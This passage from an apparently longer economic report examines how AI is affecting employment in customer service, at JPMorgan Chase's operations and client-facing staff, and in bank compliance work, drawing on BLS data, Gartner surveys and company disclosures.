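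The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that the bureau generally adjusts for new technology conservatively, for example when there is convincing evidence of a long-term structural change. It advises readers to rely on the direction of a projection more than on the exact number. The projected direction has been right, but the projected size is better read as a lower limit, unless the recent fall was mostly a correction after the pandemic.

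The Bureau of Labor Statistics also rates each occupation's exposure to AI, and customer service is in the top category, "very high". TechInformed points out that web developers are in the same category, yet the bureau expects their numbers to grow by nearly 4%. The rating combines three estimates of what AI could do with two measures of what people use it for. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that the rating doesn't distinguish work AI does alone from work it helps people do. That difference determines whether growing demand can protect a job.

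The number of customer service representatives could keep falling at its recent pace with few layoffs. The bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave the occupation. If employers left 45% of those openings unfilled, employment would fall by as much as it did in the latest year of data, without any layoffs.

### What employers report

In Gartner's latest survey, 21% of 275 customer service leaders said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). These organisations cut 16.7% of the workforce on average over 18 months.

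Gartner (2026) had published a higher figure, 31%, in April 2026. It came from a survey of 321 leaders in September and October 2025 and included companies that were only planning layoffs, up to the end of March 2027. Gartner (2025) had reported that only 20% of the 321 leaders in its October 2025 survey had reduced agent numbers because of AI. The share reporting completed cuts therefore went from 20% to 21% in about a year, which is effectively no change with samples of this size.

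If most companies had carried out their planned cuts, the latest figure should be closer to 31%. Some may still intend to make them by March 2027, and others may have decided that the AI wasn't ready or that enough people were leaving anyway.

If the companies in the latest survey were all the same size, a 16.7% cut at 21% of them would reduce total staff by 3.5% over 18 months, or about 2.3% a year. That is about half the 4.8% annual fall in US customer service jobs. Larger companies may have cut more often than small ones, which would narrow the gap. Offshoring and older kinds of automation probably explain some of the rest.

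Attrition may also explain some of it, because a manager who stops hiring may not count that as a reduction caused by AI. In the latest survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving agents to other parts of the business, while only 20% were forcing reductions. In the 2025 survey, 55% said staffing was stable although they were handling more customers, so at these companies the productivity gain led to fewer job openings.

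Gartner predicted that half of the companies that cut support staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. In the latest survey, 7% of all leaders said they had rehired after earlier reductions, and another 11% planned to within 18 months. Since 21% had cut staff because of AI, at most a third of those companies have rehired. The share could be lower, because some of the rehiring may have reversed cuts made for other reasons. Gartner didn't report how many people came back.

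### Uber and Centrica

*Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (Moon, 2026) describes one of the clearer cases of a company linking support cuts to AI. Uber made the cut in July 2026 in its community operations division, which handles customer support. *Uber trims 10 pc of customer service staff amid AI efficiency push* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that this was the first time Uber had directly tied job losses to its AI strategy. Uber also told the division's remote employees to move to designated offices, which could reduce the team further if some leave instead.

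Uber seems to have made the cut partly to prepare for AI. The executive in charge wrote in an internal memo, "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes," according to UC Today. If so, Uber cut some of the jobs before AI had taken over the work, and took the same risk as Commonwealth Bank did with its phone lines.

In a larger British case, Centrica, which owns the energy supplier British Gas, announced in July 2026 that it would cut about 1,300 jobs. *Humans actually prefer talking to an AI than a support person* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that these were customer service roles and that the chief executive attributed the cut to customers moving to digital channels and AI tools. *British Gas owner Centrica to cut 1,300 jobs* (ARY News, 2026), a Reuters story, puts the announcement in the context of volatile markets and pressure on profits. Both explanations may be true,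 since a company under pressure on profits has more reason to make savings that were already available.

Customers may move to an app because they prefer it or because the phone queue is long, and cutting phone staff makes long queues more likely. IBTimes UK's *British Gas Owner's AI Drive Leaves 1,300 Call Centre Workers Without Jobs* (2026) reports fears that vulnerable customers would be left behind. ПРАЙМ's *Британская газовая компания Centrica уволит сотни сотрудников, сообщает Sky News* (2026) says Sky News reported in November that Centrica would cut hundreds more jobs to save money, but it is unclear whether these are in customer service.

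Neither company has given a detailed public account of which contacts AI handles. Uber sends people who look for help in its app to automated support, and Centrica describes a general move from the phone to digital channels. UC Today reports that the hotel group Hyatt uses AI to change reservations and send receipts. Other companies commonly automate order tracking, password resets and basic questions about policy. In most of these cases the system looks up a record or makes a standard change to it, and nobody has to decide whether the customer deserves an exception.

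Hyatt is another example of how hard it is to tell whether AI caused a cut. It removed 30% of its in-house support staff in the Americas in 2025 but said the decision had nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's support workforce, including contractors, has reportedly fallen from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years. CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* reports that Sky, the British broadcaster and broadband provider, cut 2,000 contact centre roles in 2025 as part of an AI-led restructuring.

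### The Philippines and India

Support agents at outsourcing vendors in the Philippines and India bring in revenue for their employers, while in-house agents at the vendors' clients count as a cost. If this accounting difference determined which jobs AI shrinks, the vendors' agents should be safer.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is helping the vendors. Rogelberg (2026) reports his evidence in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Call centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to about 2 million. Unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, and in India it fell from around 7% to 6%. Slok calls this the Jevons paradox, because AI makes call centre work cheaper and so "companies are buying more of it, not less." In terms of the basic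 formula, he is claiming that the demand elasticity for support is above 1.

Slok's employment figure of 2 million seems to include IT and back-office workers, and growth in those jobs could hide a fall in call centre jobs. He took the figure from the Philippine industry association, and Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) puts the association's 2025 total for the whole outsourcing industry at about 1.9 million. Most of the period also came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused most of the growth.

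The unemployment rate is an even weaker test. The Philippine labour force is about 50 million, so if a tenth of outsourcing workers lost their jobs and found no others, the rate would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. Ordinary movements are larger than that: in the May version of her article, Rogelberg gave the rate as about 4% in March 2026, a percentage point lower than in July. The comparison also starts in a pandemic year. Slok's only evidence for India is the unemployment rate, and outsourcing is a small part of a far larger workforce there.

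Offshoring could produce the same growth without companies buying more support. Suppose a US company employs 600 agents at home and pays for 400 in the Philippines. AI lets each agent handle 25% more contacts, so the company now needs only 800 agents for the same work. If it also moves some work abroad, it might keep 320 agents at home and pay for 480 in the Philippines. The 20% rise in Philippine employment would look like the Jevons paradox, although total employment would have fallen by 20%.

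Wages give companies a strong reason to do this. Rogelberg reports that call centre workers earn between $243 and $1,948 a month in the Philippines and about $2,866 in the United States. AI may also make the move easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that companies can trade labour across countries more easily when software handles the language. The online retailer that gave its English-speaking agents AI translation did something similar.

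The national totals fit this explanation fairly well. Philippine outsourcing added an average of about 100,000 jobs a year between 2016 and 2025, while US customer service has lost about 130,000 a year since 2023. These totals don't show how many jobs moved from one country to the other, because the Philippine industry also does other kinds of work and serves other countries. But they give no sign that combined employment in the two countries is growing.

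The Philippine industry has also lowered its expectations. It expects 1.96 million workers by the end of 2026, a rise of about 3%, compared with an average of around 7% a year over the previous nine years. In 2022 it aimed for 2.5 million by 2028, but it now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, and the low end of that range is below today's level. The association's president blamed AI adoption, changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries.

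The revenue targets make Slok's explanation harder to accept. The old target was $59 billion in 2028, or $23,600 per worker. The new target is $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion, which is still $23,400 to $23,600 per worker. The industry has therefore cut its jobs forecast because it expects to sell less, rather than because it expects each worker to bring in more. Clients could still buy more support if the price per contact falls quickly, but they would spend less on it than the industry had hoped.

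Human Resources Director also cites a global forecast from the analyst firm Cavell, which is closer to Slok's view. Cavell expects the number of contact centre agents to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, and estimates that automation will prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being created. For that to happen, contacts would have to grow faster than AI could handle them, and the underlying demand for agents would have to rise by 22% in four years. That might happen where many people are getting phones, bank accounts and insurance for the first time, but it seems unlikely in the United States.

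### Why cheap agents may last longer

AI saves less when it replaces a lower-paid worker. If agents work 150 hours a month and each call takes eight minutes, the average American wage comes to about $2.55 per call, while Philippine wages come to between 22 cents and $1.73. An AI system that costs $1 per resolved call would therefore cost less than an American agent on the average wage but more than many Filipino agents. Gartner predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which would exceed the cost of many offshore agents even with the vendor's overheads and profit included.

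This may be why the jobs have fallen first in the richer country, but it gives offshore workers only limited protection. AI running costs depend on the model, and companies can use cheaper models for simple requests. The chat jobs at Commonwealth Bank's vendor in South Africa were lost despite the low wages there.

### Forrester's forecast for 2030

Slok's argument also conflicts with forecasts of large job losses in the United States. The most quoted number comes from the research firm Forrester, whose *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* forecasts that 38% of the US jobs lost to generative AI by 2030 will be in office and administrative support, a group that includes customer service. This does not mean that 38% of the workers in that group will lose their jobs.

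The office support group has about 19 million jobs. If generative AI eliminated a million US jobs, 38% of them, or 380,000, would be in office support, which is 2% of the group's jobs. For the group to lose a tenth of its jobs, AI would have to eliminate about 5 million across the economy. The 38% figure is compatible with either outcome, so it can't resolve the disagreement with Slok.

Forrester reports that US job adverts for customer service are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while adverts for all jobs are above it. It concludes that companies no longer need to add staff as inquiries increase, which would explain why 55% of leaders in Gartner's survey serve more customers with the same team. Forrester also expects many contact centres to automate less than forecasts suggest, because some handle work where a mistake creates legal or financial liability and others have systems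 that an AI agent can't connect to.

Ashish Nagar, who runs the customer service software company Level AI, makes a similar point about old systems and expects employment to fall by 10% to 30% over five to ten years. If US employment in the occupation kept falling at the recent rate of 4.8% a year, it would be down 10% in just over two years and 30% in about seven.

### Losses by contact, industry and country

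The US decline has been very uneven across industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 307,110 representatives in business support services, the industry that includes outsourced call centres, in May 2020. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 269,120. In 2025 the industry had 8% of all representatives, or roughly 210,000, a fall of about a fifth in two years and twice the rate for the whole occupation. The decline began before generative AI could have had much effect, which again suggests offshoring.

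In insurance, by contrast, the number of representatives rose. Insurers and insurance agencies employed about 285,000 in May 2023, and their 12% share in 2025 implies about 320,000. The shares are rounded and the 2025 total is on a slightly different basis, but neither problem is large enough to reverse the increase. Insurance questions often depend on the terms of one customer's policy, and the bureau gives confirming coverage as an example of the complex inquiries that companies will keep in-house. The bureau expects demand to weaken most in retail, where many questions are about orders and returns.

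Rising pay also suggests the simpler jobs have gone first. The median hourly wage for representatives rose 13% between May 2023 and May 2025, from $19.08 to $21.53, while the number of jobs fell 9%. Business support services pays less than the other large employers of representatives, so job losses there raise the median even if nobody's pay increases. Forrester reports that pay growth has stalled since then, so the remaining workers may not be gaining much from doing harder work.

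So far the clearest losses are in routine requests, in chat more than on the phone, and at outsourcing vendors in the United States. The British evidence is limited to large cuts at a few companies, and there is too little Indian evidence to show a change in either direction. The Philippines is still adding jobs, but more slowly. Agents at American and Philippine vendors all work in revenue centres, but only the American vendors are losing jobs. What an agent costs and how routine the calls are explain this difference better than whether the job is in a cost centre or a revenue centre.

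## JPMorgan Chase: operations shrink while client-facing roles grow

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, reports its headcount in categories that roughly match the forecast's division between cost centres and revenue centres. In 2025 its operations staff fell by 4% and its revenue-producing staff rose by 4%, while total headcount hardly changed. A similar shift was hard to find in Salesforce's accounts, but JPMorgan publishes the figures directly. But the bank had told its managers to hire in this pattern, so the figures alone can't show how much AI contributed.

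### What the categories contain

The changes in the table come from JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2026), a set of slides for investors. The descriptions are based partly on footnotes in the bank's *Form 8-K* (2025).

| Category | What it contains | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue-producing and front-office support | Bankers, advisers and others who deal with clients, and the staff who directly support them | +4% |
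| Technology | Technology staff and "tech adjacent" roles | +1% |
| Operations | Payment and statement processing, account servicing, fraud work | −4% |
| Support | Other business functions, which the bank doesn't list | −2% |
| All employees | 318,512 people, according to Business Today (2026) | About 0% |

The description of operations comes from the consumer bank's breakdown of its spending, so operations in the investment bank may look different. Account servicing includes customers' calls, so the bank's helplines are in the shrinking category. Support presumably covers functions such as human resources and finance. The bank is also automating some compliance and controls work, but it doesn't say which category those staff belong to.

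These categories only partly match the division between cost centres and revenue centres. An assistant who prepares a banker's documents brings in no revenue but belongs to the client-facing category, which grew. Technology, usually a cost centre, also grew slightly.

The bank gives percentages but not the number of people in each category. If a third of its staff were in the revenue-producing category, a 4% rise would be about 4,200 people, and operations and support together would have lost roughly as many.

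### An instruction to hire only where it brings growth

JPMorgan Chase's headcount grew from 257,000 in 2019 to 317,000 in 2024, partly through acquisitions. At its investor day in May 2025, the bank said it had asked its leaders to support further growth with their existing staff, and that it would keep investing in "high-certainty areas such as bankers, advisors and branches."

The bank called this policy "living within our means". In JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), the chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, explained that it was meant to stop managers from hiring automatically whenever they had a problem or an opportunity, while making clear that revenue growth came first. He said it was not a hiring freeze. The policy resembles the budgeting argument for the forecast, except that head office made the distinction explicit instead of leaving it to each manager's incentives.

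Barnum said the bank would take a more flexible approach in 2026 and had budgeted for extra technology staff to build products and features for clients. The bank therefore seems to favour work that leads to revenue, even if the people doing it don't sell anything.

### The forecast for operations staff

At the 2025 investor day, the consumer bank also said it expected operations headcount to fall by 10% over about five years while the volume of work grew by at least 25%. *JPMorgan Chase Says AI Could Cut Headcount By 10% in Some Divisions* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Marianne Lake, who runs the consumer bank, attributed the expected reduction to AI and thought the actual cut would be larger.

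If 90% of the staff handle 125% of the work, each person handles about 39% more work than before (1.25 / 0.90 = 1.39). The bank compared this plan with its record for the previous five years. Both sets of figures exclude mortgages, and the bank calls the comparison illustrative.

| | 2019 to 2024 | Next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of work | +28% | +25% or more |
| Operations headcount | +13% | −10% |
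| Work per employee (calculated from the rows above) | +13% | +39% |
| The same gain per year | 2.5% | 6.8% |

The work grows at about the same rate in both periods, so the bank switches from adding jobs to cutting them only because productivity grows faster in the second. If productivity rose by only 13% again, the bank would need about 10% more operations staff, not 10% fewer.

Growth still protects many jobs in this plan. A bank with the same 39% productivity gain but no extra work would need 28% fewer staff. The extra work comes mostly from customers opening accounts and making more payments, not from cheaper operations.

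In 2025, the first year, accounts per operations employee in the consumer bank rose by 6%, close to the required pace. The acceleration was smaller than it appears from the table, because accounts per employee had already risen by more than 25% between 2019 and 2024, or at least 4.6% a year. This measure probably includes mortgage operations, which would have needed fewer people as new mortgage lending collapsed.

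The number of accounts is also an imperfect measure of work. Customers made 29% fewer servicing calls per account in 2024 than in 2019, so an employee could handle more accounts without answering more calls. Much of the drop probably came from customers using the bank's app, and it began before generative AI was available.

### Units that shrank by 30% to 40%

On an earnings call on 14 July 2026, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said AI had already cut staff by 30% to 40% in some units, according to Cyber Daily's *AI eliminated 30–40% of staff in some JPMorgan units, says CEO* (2026). These cuts are proportionally much larger than those in the operations plan, but they may involve few people. If units that shrank by 35% had accounted for the whole 4% fall in operations staff in 2025, they would have employed only about 11% of operations staff before the cuts.

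Dimon also said the bank had reassigned many of these employees, according to PYMNTS's *Dimon Says AI Will Make Banking Better and Tougher*. Evident, which tracks AI use at banks, found that JPMorgan's total headcount had grown over the previous year despite the cuts.

He had described the policy in February, during a question session at JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update*. He said that AI had displaced some staff, that the bank had offered them other jobs, and that it had "huge redeployment plans". In *Letter to Shareholders*, the chief operating officer, Piepszak (2026), wrote that the bank would reinvest freed capacity in growth. She said that "the goal is not fewer headcount", although she expected headcount to fall in certain jobs.

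The bank has not said how many people accepted another job, what work they moved to or whether their pay changed. A payments clerk can't easily become a wealth adviser, so many may have moved to other operations teams or to front-office support.

Redeployment protects existing workers but not necessarily the number of jobs. When a displaced employee fills a vacancy, the bank doesn't need to hire from outside. With total headcount flat, much of the harm from automation may therefore fall on people the bank would otherwise have hired.

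A bank that is adding jobs elsewhere can also redeploy staff more easily. The six largest US banks cut a combined 10,600 jobs in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026). JPMorgan's total was flat, so the other five lost about 1.4% of their combined staff.

Some of the time AI saves has no visible effect on headcount. Dimon said 150,000 employees use the bank's internal AI platform each week and think it saves them about four hours. If they are right, the total is 600,000 hours a week, equivalent to 15,000 full-time jobs or nearly 5% of the workforce. Dimon said the bank doesn't treat these hours as a reduction in headcount. Employees may overestimate the saving, or they may spend the time on work they used to leave undone, as lawyers in a discretionary cost centre do when they review more contracts.

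### If customers get the savings

Dimon doesn't expect the cuts to raise the bank's profits for long. "You don't uniquely benefit from AI," he said on the July call, as quoted by The Motley Fool (2026). He argued that rival banks will have similar tools, and competition will turn most of the gains into lower prices, better products and fewer errors. Barnum made the general point in February, when he said in JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* that ever-expanding margins were "not consistent with capitalism".

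If Dimon is right, competition will spread the job cuts. A bank that keeps all its operations staff will have higher costs than its rivals, and it won't be able to cover the difference by charging customers more. It will then be under pressure to cut jobs, even if its managers would prefer to keep everyone.

Lower prices might create some jobs, but probably few in operations. Suppose operations make up 10% of a bank's costs and productivity there rises by 39%. The cost of operations falls by 28%, which lowers the bank's total costs by 2.8%. If the bank passes on the whole saving and the demand elasticity for its services is 1, customers buy about 3% more. Operations headcount still falls by 26%. Client-facing headcount rises by about 3% if each sale takes as much staff time as before.

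The gain may also reach customers as better service, which could reduce the work further. A bank that makes fewer mistakes receives fewer complaints, and one that catches more fraud has fewer disputed payments to investigate.

The argument is somewhat more encouraging for client-facing staff. If every bank has equally cheap operations, banks have more reason to compete on advice and personal service. Lake expects price competition but thinks JPMorgan also competes on trust and customer relationships. She described rivals' branch strategies as "shockingly similar" to her own. If several banks open branches in the same towns, they may all hire more people while mostly taking customers from one another.

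JPMorgan's profits give some reason to doubt that competition works this quickly. In 2025 the bank earned a 20% return on tangible common equity, a measure of profit relative to shareholders' capital. It was the eighth year in a row that the return was at or above 17%, the bank's target. The bank has used machine learning in fraud detection and marketing for much of that time. If it can also keep part of its savings from generative AI as profit, prices will fall by less, and cheaper banking will create even fewer jobs.

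### How much of the shift is due to AI

The hiring instruction could have produced the 2025 figures even if AI had contributed nothing. The bank had just increased its staff by 23% in five years, and some teams may have had people to spare. It then told managers to avoid hiring except in client-facing roles, so operations and support would have shrunk as people left.

Client-facing roles also seem to have grown in 2025 at about the same rate as before. The consumer bank's field staff, who include branch employees, grew by about 4% a year from 2019 to 2024, the same rate as the revenue-producing category in 2025. Total headcount grew by 4.3% a year from 2019 to 2024. Field staff and the revenue-producing category are not identical groups, but the comparison suggests that the main change in 2025 was that the rest of the bank stopped growing.

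Hiring of wealth advisers shows no sign of speeding up either. The consumer bank added about 500 in 2023 and about 300 in each of the next two years. Lake (2026), in *Letter to Shareholders*, reports that the bank now has more than 6,000 advisers and attributes much of the growth in wealth management to clients' demand for human advice.

JPMorgan's new branches need staff whether or not the bank uses AI. It has opened more than 1,000 since 2018 and planned over 160 more for 2026. Its business also grew in 2025, with 3% more consumer-bank customers and over 7% more revenue across the whole bank, excluding a one-off gain on Visa shares in 2024. Revenue therefore grew faster than revenue-producing staff. Rising share prices and busy financial markets explain part of the difference, but these figures are not evidence that AI made the bank want unusually many salespeople.

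The bank says that higher revenue is its largest benefit from AI, ahead of lower costs and reduced fraud. It doesn't publish the amounts or estimate how many jobs AI has removed or added in each category. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean more jobs, as with the online retailer's chatbot.

Changes of 2% to 4% in one year are also small enough to have ordinary causes. If the bank moved a team from operations to front-office support, one category would shrink and the other would grow while everyone did the same work. Outsourcing some processing would reduce operations headcount too. Several more years of falling operations staff and rising volumes would be better evidence, especially if the bank published the number of people in each category.

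This pattern may not hold over the next few years. People Matters reports that in May 2026 Dimon expected the bank to hire more AI specialists and data scientists and fewer people for some traditional banking roles. If those roles include selling to clients, the bank would be hiring fewer people for some revenue jobs while adding technology jobs.

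## Bank compliance: automation of work that regulators require

Compliance staff make sure that a bank follows the law, and much of their work is checking customers. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and where their money comes from. Anti-money-laundering (AML) checks look for suspicious payments once the account is open. Compliance is usually a cost centre, so forecasters commonly expect it to shrink along with customer support. In May 2026 Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that works mainly in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, announced job cuts that include compliance. But a bank is less free to reduce its checks than a shop is to reduce its customer support, and regulators expect a person to be accountable for the result.

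### One customer file and one alert

Suppose a furniture importer wants to open a business account. A bank employee collects the company's registration papers and its directors' passports and works out who ultimately owns it. The employee then screens the names against lists of politicians, people under sanctions and others who carry extra risk. If the owner is wealthy, somebody writes a memo on how she made her money. The bank gives the company a risk rating, and an authorised person accepts or rejects the company as a customer. Staff repeat the checks later, more often if the risk is high.

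Once the account is open, software monitors the payments. When the importer receives £90,000 from a company it has never dealt with, the software raises an alert. A junior analyst gathers the account history, the KYC file and any news about the other company. Most alerts are false alarms, which the analyst closes with a note explaining why. If the payment still looks odd, a more senior investigator decides whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report.

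Banks now use AI in nearly every step, though few use it in all of them.

| Step | What AI can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| KYC: gather documents | Reads them and extracts the details | Follows up on gaps and odd ownership structures |
| KYC: screen names | Dismisses most false matches | Rules on matches that may be real |
| KYC: explain the owner's wealth | Drafts the memo | Checks and approves it |
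| KYC: accept the customer | Summarises the file | Decides, and answers for the decision |
| AML: investigate the alert | Collects the evidence and drafts the case note | Closes the alert or passes it on |
| AML: report to the authorities | Drafts much of the report | Decides whether to file it |

AI can save compliance teams a lot of time. KPMG's *Mind the gaps*, based on interviews with 20 compliance leaders at US banks, reports that AI fills in 50% to 70% of the text of suspicious activity reports. It also reports that AI removes 80% to 90% of false alarms in sanctions screening, and that summarising tools cut case preparation from 45 minutes to seconds. These figures describe particular tools, and KPMG sells compliance services that use AI, so a typical bank probably gains less.

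The interviews also suggest that regulators won't accept AI as the final decision-maker on a case. How many jobs this protects depends on how much of an analyst's time goes into the decision. Suppose an analyst spends 45 minutes gathering evidence on each alert and 15 minutes reading it and deciding. If AI does the gathering and the number of alerts stays the same, a team of 32 analysts can shrink to eight with a person still responsible for every decision.

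In sanctions screening, human responsibility may protect even fewer jobs. If a tool removes most false alarms before an analyst sees them, nobody decides those cases individually. People are responsible for how the bank set up the tool and for the cases it passes to analysts.

AI mostly takes over the work of junior staff. eFinancialCareers' *How AI is changing financial services compliance* cites the compliance software company WorkFusion, which describes the traditional department as a pyramid of many junior analysts, fewer investigators and a few senior experts. The experts usually started as junior analysts. A bank that stops hiring juniors could save money for years before it runs short of people who can judge difficult cases.

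### Deployments at JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other banks

*Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows*, a Risk.net article, describes JPMorgan's plan for a client onboarding system built around AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The bank expected the system to finish in under a minute work that used to take up to five days.

A know-your-customer (KYC) file that takes five days to complete may need only two hours of work, because it spends the rest of the time in queues or waiting for documents. Automating it would then save the bank two hours of wages, but the client could start doing business five days sooner. Faster KYC checks may therefore benefit the bank more through earlier revenue than through lower costs, even though compliance is a cost centre.

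JPMorgan uses AI in its controls reviews, in which staff examine the bank's safeguards against errors and misconduct. Mary Erdoes, who runs asset and wealth management, told investors in February 2026 that each reviewer had to read more than 50 pages, compare them and ask the right questions. Her division tried an AI tool with 200 people. It has since spread to 3,000 people across the bank, which has identified another 3,000 to 5,000 who could use it. Current and potential users together would make up about 2% of JPMorgan's workforce.

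Erdoes said the tool reduced errors and freed people for more valuable work, but she gave no figures for time or jobs saved. As in other discretionary cost centres, the bank may use the extra capacity to review more thoroughly instead of cutting spending.

Goldman Sachs has named six areas that it wants to redesign around AI, but it has not published measured results for compliance. *It's not the AI, stupid* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) lists the areas as KYC and client onboarding, regulatory risk, enterprise risk, lending, vendor management and sales enablement. Sales enablement directly supports revenue, so Goldman is not reserving AI for cost centres.

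Bank of Singapore cut the time its staff take to draft a memo on a client's source of wealth from ten days to one hour. Mousavizadeh and Ayles, founders of the research company Evident, use this result to illustrate what Goldman might achieve in KYC. The memo is only one part of the file, and they estimate that leading banks can automate about 40% of the whole KYC process. If that means 40% of the working time, a bank would have to process two-thirds more files to keep the same number of staff busy.

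Deutsche Bank has reported that software that looks for market abuse by traders reduced false alarms by 25%, according to *AI layoff bubble* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026). AI agents gather the trading records and messages for each alert and write a commentary, but analysts still close or escalate it. The reduction is much smaller than the 80% to 90% that KPMG reports for sanctions screening, perhaps because software can rule out a wrong name more easily than it can recognise an innocent trade.

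### Standard Chartered's plan for 2030

Standard Chartered (2026) told investors on 19 May that it would reduce headcount by more than 15% in its corporate functions, its term for technology, operations and all its support areas. The affected functions include risk management, regulatory compliance and human resources. Retail Banker International reports that the bank had 52,271 back-office employees at the end of 2025, so a 15% cut would remove about 7,800 jobs by 2030.

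The bank has not said how many of these jobs are in compliance. Its corporate functions employ almost two-thirds of its staff, so most of the cuts could fall on technology and payment processing. A spokesperson said the cuts would not affect the client-facing parts of wealth management and private banking (Burroughes, 2026, *Standard Chartered Brings Forward Wealth, Retail Banking Net New Money Targets*), which is consistent with the forecast.

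Standard Chartered also wants to raise income per employee by about 20% by 2028. In its press release, the bank forecasts income growth of 5% to 7% a year from 2025 to 2028, or 16% to 23% in total. That would come close to meeting the target without any fall in total headcount.

The two targets leave room for hiring. If income grows by 6% a year and the bank makes three-fifths of its back-office cuts by 2028 without hiring elsewhere, income per employee will rise by about 26%. The bank may expect to add client-facing staff or to make most of the cuts after 2028, or it may have chosen a target it could easily beat.

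The chief executive, Bill Winters, attributed the cuts to AI more directly than most bank leaders had. He said that "job role reductions in favour of the machines" would accelerate and that the bank was replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment. Three days later he apologised for upsetting staff but did not retract the remark, according to Reuters' *StanChart CEO apologises for 'upset caused' by AI comments* (2026).

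It is harder to tell how much of the reduction AI will cause. In a question session transcribed by Standard Chartered (2026), Winters said the bank doesn't give a separate figure for AI spending because nearly every project now includes some AI. The bank has also simplified its organisation, going from eight regions to three and combining over 100 applications used by operations staff into 30 standard workflows. Tanuj Kapilashrami, the chief operating officer, credited this kind of standardisation with making KYC checks faster and presented AI as the next step.

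The bank says output per operations employee rose by 30% over the last couple of years. Another gain of that size across the corporate functions would let 15% fewer people handle about 10% more work. The bank could therefore reach its 2030 target by improving at roughly its recent pace, as long as the volume of work doesn't grow too quickly.

The plan may also move jobs between countries. Standard Chartered employs 43% of its staff in large service centres. Computing's *Standard Chartered unveils job cuts as automation drive intensifies* predicted the biggest effects in Chennai, Bengaluru, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw. But in August Kapilashrami said headcount in India would grow as the centres there took on more sophisticated work, according to Business Standard's *Standard Chartered expects India tech hub roles to grow as AI expands* (2026).

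The Indian centres employ about 22,000 people. If they all count as corporate-function staff and their number doesn't fall, the cuts have to come from the other 30,000, who would lose about one job in four. Routine compliance jobs could still disappear in Chennai while the bank hires more engineers and risk analysts there.

Many of the cuts may not involve dismissals. The Next Web's *Standard Chartered will cut 7,800 back-office jobs to ‘the machines’ by 2030* (2026) reports that the bank will rely partly on people leaving and partly on redeployment, though Winters didn't say how much it will rely on each. A 15% reduction over five years is about 3% a year, and most large employers lose more people than that anyway. Kapilashrami said existing employees filled over half of the bank's new jobs last year, up from less than 30% about 18 months ago. As at JPMorgan, outside candidates who would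 otherwise have been hired may lose the most.

### Current use and estimated potential

Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, as well as AI vendors and regulators. It found that 81% of the firms were adopting AI at some level, but only 14% regarded it as transforming their organisation. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) adds that 52% were experimenting with AI agents and that the effects so far were mostly efficiency gains.

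The Financial Services Skills Commission, which represents financial employers, estimates that AI could automate 30% to 50% of the tasks in most roles in *A Workforce Transformed* (2026), its report to the UK Treasury. The table gives more specific figures for compliance, as reported by eFinancialCareers.

| Measure | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Firms automating fraud detection (Cambridge) | 29% | Current use |
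| Firms working towards automated fraud detection (Cambridge) | 28% | Plans |
| Firms using or exploring AI in compliance (Wolters Kluwer, a software company) | 28% | Current use and plans together |
| Regulatory compliance that AI agents could automate (Skills Commission) | 27% | Potential |
| Compliance monitoring that AI agents could automate (Skills Commission) | 42% | Potential |

The 27% and 29% figures measure different things. A firm counts as automating fraud detection even if AI handles only a small part of it, so the 29% doesn't measure how much work AI has taken over. The 27% is a share of the work itself, but nobody has automated that much of it yet. Research by the Skills Commission, done at about the same time as the Cambridge survey, found that most institutions were still experimenting with AI agents. Use has probably grown since.

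If the estimates are comparable, regulatory compliance is slightly less open to automation than most financial jobs, and compliance monitoring is closer to the middle of the range. The difference is plausible because monitoring involves repeatedly checking transactions and records, while regulatory compliance also includes interpreting new rules and advising on products.

If AI took over 42% of the working time in compliance monitoring, banks would need 72% more of that work to keep all the staff who do it. The Skills Commission still thinks large job losses are unlikely soon, and expects staff to supervise AI agents and review their output. That is believable while firms are still testing the technology, but supervising a reliable system should take fewer people than doing the work.

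Firms are more optimistic about jobs at their own organisation than across the industry. In the Cambridge survey, 24% expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs in the industry and 10% expected a net gain, but 36% expected a net gain at their own organisation. More than half of the respondents were financial technology companies, many of them small and perhaps growing, and these may well hire more staff while large banks cut jobs. Firms that are keen on AI may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

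### How regulators affect the volume of work

The demand for compliance work at banks depends heavily on what the rules require and how strictly regulators enforce them. A bank that does too few know-your-customer (KYC) checks may save money without annoying its customers, who might even prefer fewer checks, but regulators can fine it or restrict its business. In customer support, the pressure comes from customers instead, and a company can choose to answer them slowly or badly if it is prepared to lose some of them.

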